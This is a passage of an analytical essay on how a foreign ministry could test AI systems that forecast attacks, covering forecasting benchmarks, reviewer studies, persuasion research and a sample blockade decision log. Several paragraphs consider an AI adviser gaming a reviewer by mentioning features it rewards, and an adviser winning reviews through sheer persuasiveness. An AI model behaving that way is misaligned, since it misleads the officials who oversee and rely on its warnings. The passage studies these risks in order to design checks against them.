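A second, equally informative fact would raise the ratio in favour of the 80% service to about 4 to 1, provided it was not another sign of the same activity. No number of such facts could raise it above 8 to 1, the ratio that a signed order to attack would give and that an actual attack would have given.

The forecast has to be for a date before the government responds, because the neighbour may move supplies forward or send them home once it sees the brigades. The facts it predicts also have to distinguish an attack from a bluff. In 1973 an analyst could have counted the Egyptian troops near the canal correctly and still misjudged Sadat's intentions. The figures of nine in ten and three in ten should come from past crises, or at least from somebody other than the adviser, because a system that exaggerates danger will probably also exaggerate what each sign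 means.

AI systems may be weakest on the facts that would help a government most. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested language models on the Middle East war that began in late February 2026. They gave the models only the news available at each of 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, and asked 42 questions whose answers they could later check against events. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals among several governments. If this holds more widely, a ministry can expect better answers about fuel stocks than about what a foreign leader has decided, although the leader's decision is much stronger evidence about whether an attack was coming.

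Li and colleagues also found that some questions about an unfinished war have no final answer, because an event that hasn't happened yet may still happen. A ministry would avoid part of this problem by asking what had happened by a fixed past date.

### Questions the adviser cannot influence

A ministry that relies on an AI system's results in public contests is assuming that the same skill carries over to warnings.

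The evidence that a language model's skill on forecasting tests carries over to strategic advice is weak. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) found that models' forecasting ability varied sharply with the subject and with how the question was asked. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that real-world skill is hard to infer from test results. It also warns of temporal leakage, in which a model tested on past events has already seen information from after the forecast date. Skill at one kind of task may not help with another, as the title of *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) states.

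A forecaster can have a high average score and still be useless for warning of conflict. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on whether conflicts would escalate. In 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, it never predicted an escalation. It was right in 115 cases, or 96%, but missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model did better in regions where escalations occurred, using only eleven numbers about recent events and no country names. Current models may well do better than GPT-4o, but always predicting "no escalation" would still produce a high average.

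The Brier score barely penalises a system for missing rare escalations. A system that gave every one of the 120 cases a 0% chance would score 0.042. Suppose another system gave a 40% chance to fifteen cases, including all five escalations, and 0% to the rest. A foreign ministry would find it far more useful, but the score would improve only to 0.028. A ministry should therefore also look separately at the cases that ended badly.

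The best test questions would resemble the warnings. A ministry could ask the system about border crises between distant countries that the ministry cannot influence. Those countries respond to their own warnings, so the ministry would have to score all-in forecasts, which account for such responses. The scores would not show how well the system judges the danger to a country that does nothing. The ministry could then check whether the systems that do best on distant crises also do best on intermediate facts in its own crises. If they don't, it has little reason to rely on the distant scores.

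### Can reviewers judge the reasoning?

A ministry could also have experts read the system's explanation. As with process grades for human analysts, this helps only if better explanations come with better forecasts.

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, tested whether people can recognize accurate forecasts from their written explanations. They used data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants could explain their forecasts in writing, and others who had worked on the same questions rated some of the explanations without seeing the probabilities. Across 5,190 explanations, the correlation between average rating and forecast accuracy was only 0.07. The correlation between rating and length was 0.62, although longer explanations did not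 come with more accurate forecasts. The raters also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of a poor forecast.

The 0.07 correlation is low partly because luck has a large effect on any single forecast. Even a forecaster's accuracy in the previous season correlated at only about 0.13 with the accuracy of an individual forecast. When Karvetski and colleagues averaged the ratings over at least ten explanations by the same person, the correlation with that person's accuracy rose to 0.40. Reviewers are therefore more useful for judging an adviser over many warnings than for deciding whether to believe a single warning.

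AI reviewers did somewhat better in the same tournament. GPT-4o marked each explanation for sixty features, such as statistical reasoning and oversimplification, and a formula combined the marks using weights learned from earlier seasons. The combined scores had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy on the explanations that people had rated. In a separate study with different forecasters, the correlation was 0.16, slightly lower than the 0.19 for human ratings. The formula was better at identifying bad forecasts than the best ones, so a ministry might use it to decide which warnings need a second look.

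People wrote all these explanations without knowing which features GPT-4o would look for. An AI adviser trained to get good marks from such a reviewer could learn to mention statistics and alternative scenarios without forecasting any better. The weights also came from past outcomes. If a ministry learned them from cases where it heeded a warning and prevented the harm, advisers who had missed the danger would look correct, and the weights would reward their reasoning.

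Other studies compare AI reviewers only with human ones. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), AI judges marked the reasoning behind 170 forecasts and came within 0.42 points of human raters, on average, on a five-point scale. Judges and raters can differ that little and still disagree about which answers are better. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, the AI judge's marks differed from those of three human graders by an average of only 0.75 points on a ten-point scale, but the correlation between their marks was just 0.34. When most answers deserve similar marks, a judge can be close every time and still rank them poorly. Even strong agreement with people would not prove much if, as in the tournament, people's ratings of an explanation hardly predict whether the forecast is accurate.

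### When the adviser is more persuasive than the reviewer

An AI adviser might also win a review because it argues well. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people discuss British policy questions by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had helped choose the topics and had been paid to prepare for about eight hours. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did. In another experiment, an AI system increased donations to a charity, relative to a neutral conversation, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

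The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. They wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants hardly noticed errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of 0.05 with participants' sense that it had lied or made things up.

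The participants in these experiments were online survey takers chatting about politics, and the researchers had told the AI systems to persuade them. Officials reviewing a warning have more expertise and can check claims against secret reports. But knowledge gave participants only limited protection. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the topic and 7.0 among those who knew less. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but a cabinet facing an attack has to decide within days.

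Limiting the length of warnings would help. When Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI system write replies of about 55 words and wait about a minute and a half before sending them, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Since the tournament raters also favoured long explanations, a ministry could require every warning to fit on one page and have staff check each factual claim before the reviewers see it. Reviewers could also record their marks before questioning the system. However, the page limit would sometimes exclude evidence that the warning was right.

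### A decision log for a blockade warning

All these checks are easier if someone records what the adviser forecast and what the government did. Suppose an AI system warns an island state on 1 March that its neighbour may blockade the main port. The system and the government agree to count it as a blockade if the neighbour's navy turns back at least five merchant ships by 31 March. A clerk opens a log on 1 March and adds the government's actions as they happen.

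| Entry | What the clerk records | When someone can score it |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline forecast** | 70% chance of a blockade if the government does nothing new | Never, because the government acted |
| **Forecast with naval escorts** | 30% if an ally's warships escort merchant ships | After one month |
| **Forecast with talks** | 50% if the government offers talks on fishing rights instead | Never, because the government chose escorts |
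| **Warships** | 90% chance that at least 12 of the neighbour's warships were in its two nearest ports on 1 March | After one month, from satellite photographs |
| **Fuel** | 69% chance that the neighbour imported twice its usual amount of naval fuel in January and February: 90% if it had decided on a blockade, 20% if not | After one year, from trade statistics |
| **Decision** | 70% chance that the neighbour's leader had decided on a blockade by 1 March | Perhaps never, because it needs a defector or an open archive |
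| **Action and date** | The government asks for escorts on 3 March, and the first convoy sails on 6 March | No score, but it shows which forecast applies |
| **Who saw the forecast** | Nine ministers and the ally's defence ministry from 1 March; a newspaper reports the warning, without figures, on 10 March | No score, but it shows who could have reacted |
| **Evidence for the warning** | Orders to intercept merchant ships; a message recalling the fleet because of the escorts | Whenever it appears |
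| **Evidence against it** | A naval exercise, planned the previous year, that explains the ships and the fuel | Whenever it appears |

On the first day, the ministry can check whether the fuel forecast is consistent with the log's other probabilities. Under the log's assumptions, the neighbour will blockade the port only if it had already decided to by 1 March, and only a response would stop it. The fuel forecast should therefore be 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%, which matches the logged figure.

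By 31 March nobody has turned back any merchant ships. The forecast with escorts gets a good Brier score of 0.09, and if photographs show 14 warships in the two ports, the forecast about them gets 0.01. But a system that had given a 5% chance of a blockade with escorts would have scored even better, at 0.0025, though its estimate might have been badly wrong. The scorer also has to consider the newspaper report. If the neighbour cancelled its plans because it read that its target knew about them, the escorts may have had nothing to do with it, and the forecast would not show what escorts achieve even though it fits the outcome.

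The fuel statistics come out the next year. If imports doubled, a committee member who had seen a 70% chance that the neighbour had decided on a blockade should raise that estimate to 91%, and a sceptic who had started at 20% should raise theirs to 53%. If imports did not double, the two should lower their estimates to 23% and 3%. Either way they still disagree, but they can see that the disagreement comes from their starting points. These calculations use the system's own estimates that imports had a 90% chance of doubling if the neighbour had decided on a blockade and a 20% chance if it had not, so the committee should first ask naval historians how often fleets buy extra fuel before ordinary exercises.

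The baseline forecast never gets a score, even with strong evidence in its favour. A signed blockade order dated February would show whether the entry about the leader's decision was right and would strongly support the baseline, but bad weather or a quarrel among the neighbour's admirals might still have stopped the blockade.

The clerk should also save the exact version of the AI system, the wording of the questions and the documents it could read. A year later, the ministry could ask the same version new questions, giving it only what was available on 1 March. It could test, for instance, whether an irrelevant remark changes the 70%. A newer version would not be suitable for this test, because its training data might include news reports about that March.

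If the ministry issued twenty such warnings a year with five checkable facts in each, it would have a hundred scored forecasts. It should not let the adviser choose all the facts, because a developer that wants its contract renewed would fill the log with things everyone already knows, such as the number of ships visible in the harbour. The ministry could discourage this by having a junior analyst forecast the same facts from public sources and giving the system credit only when it beats the analyst's forecasts.
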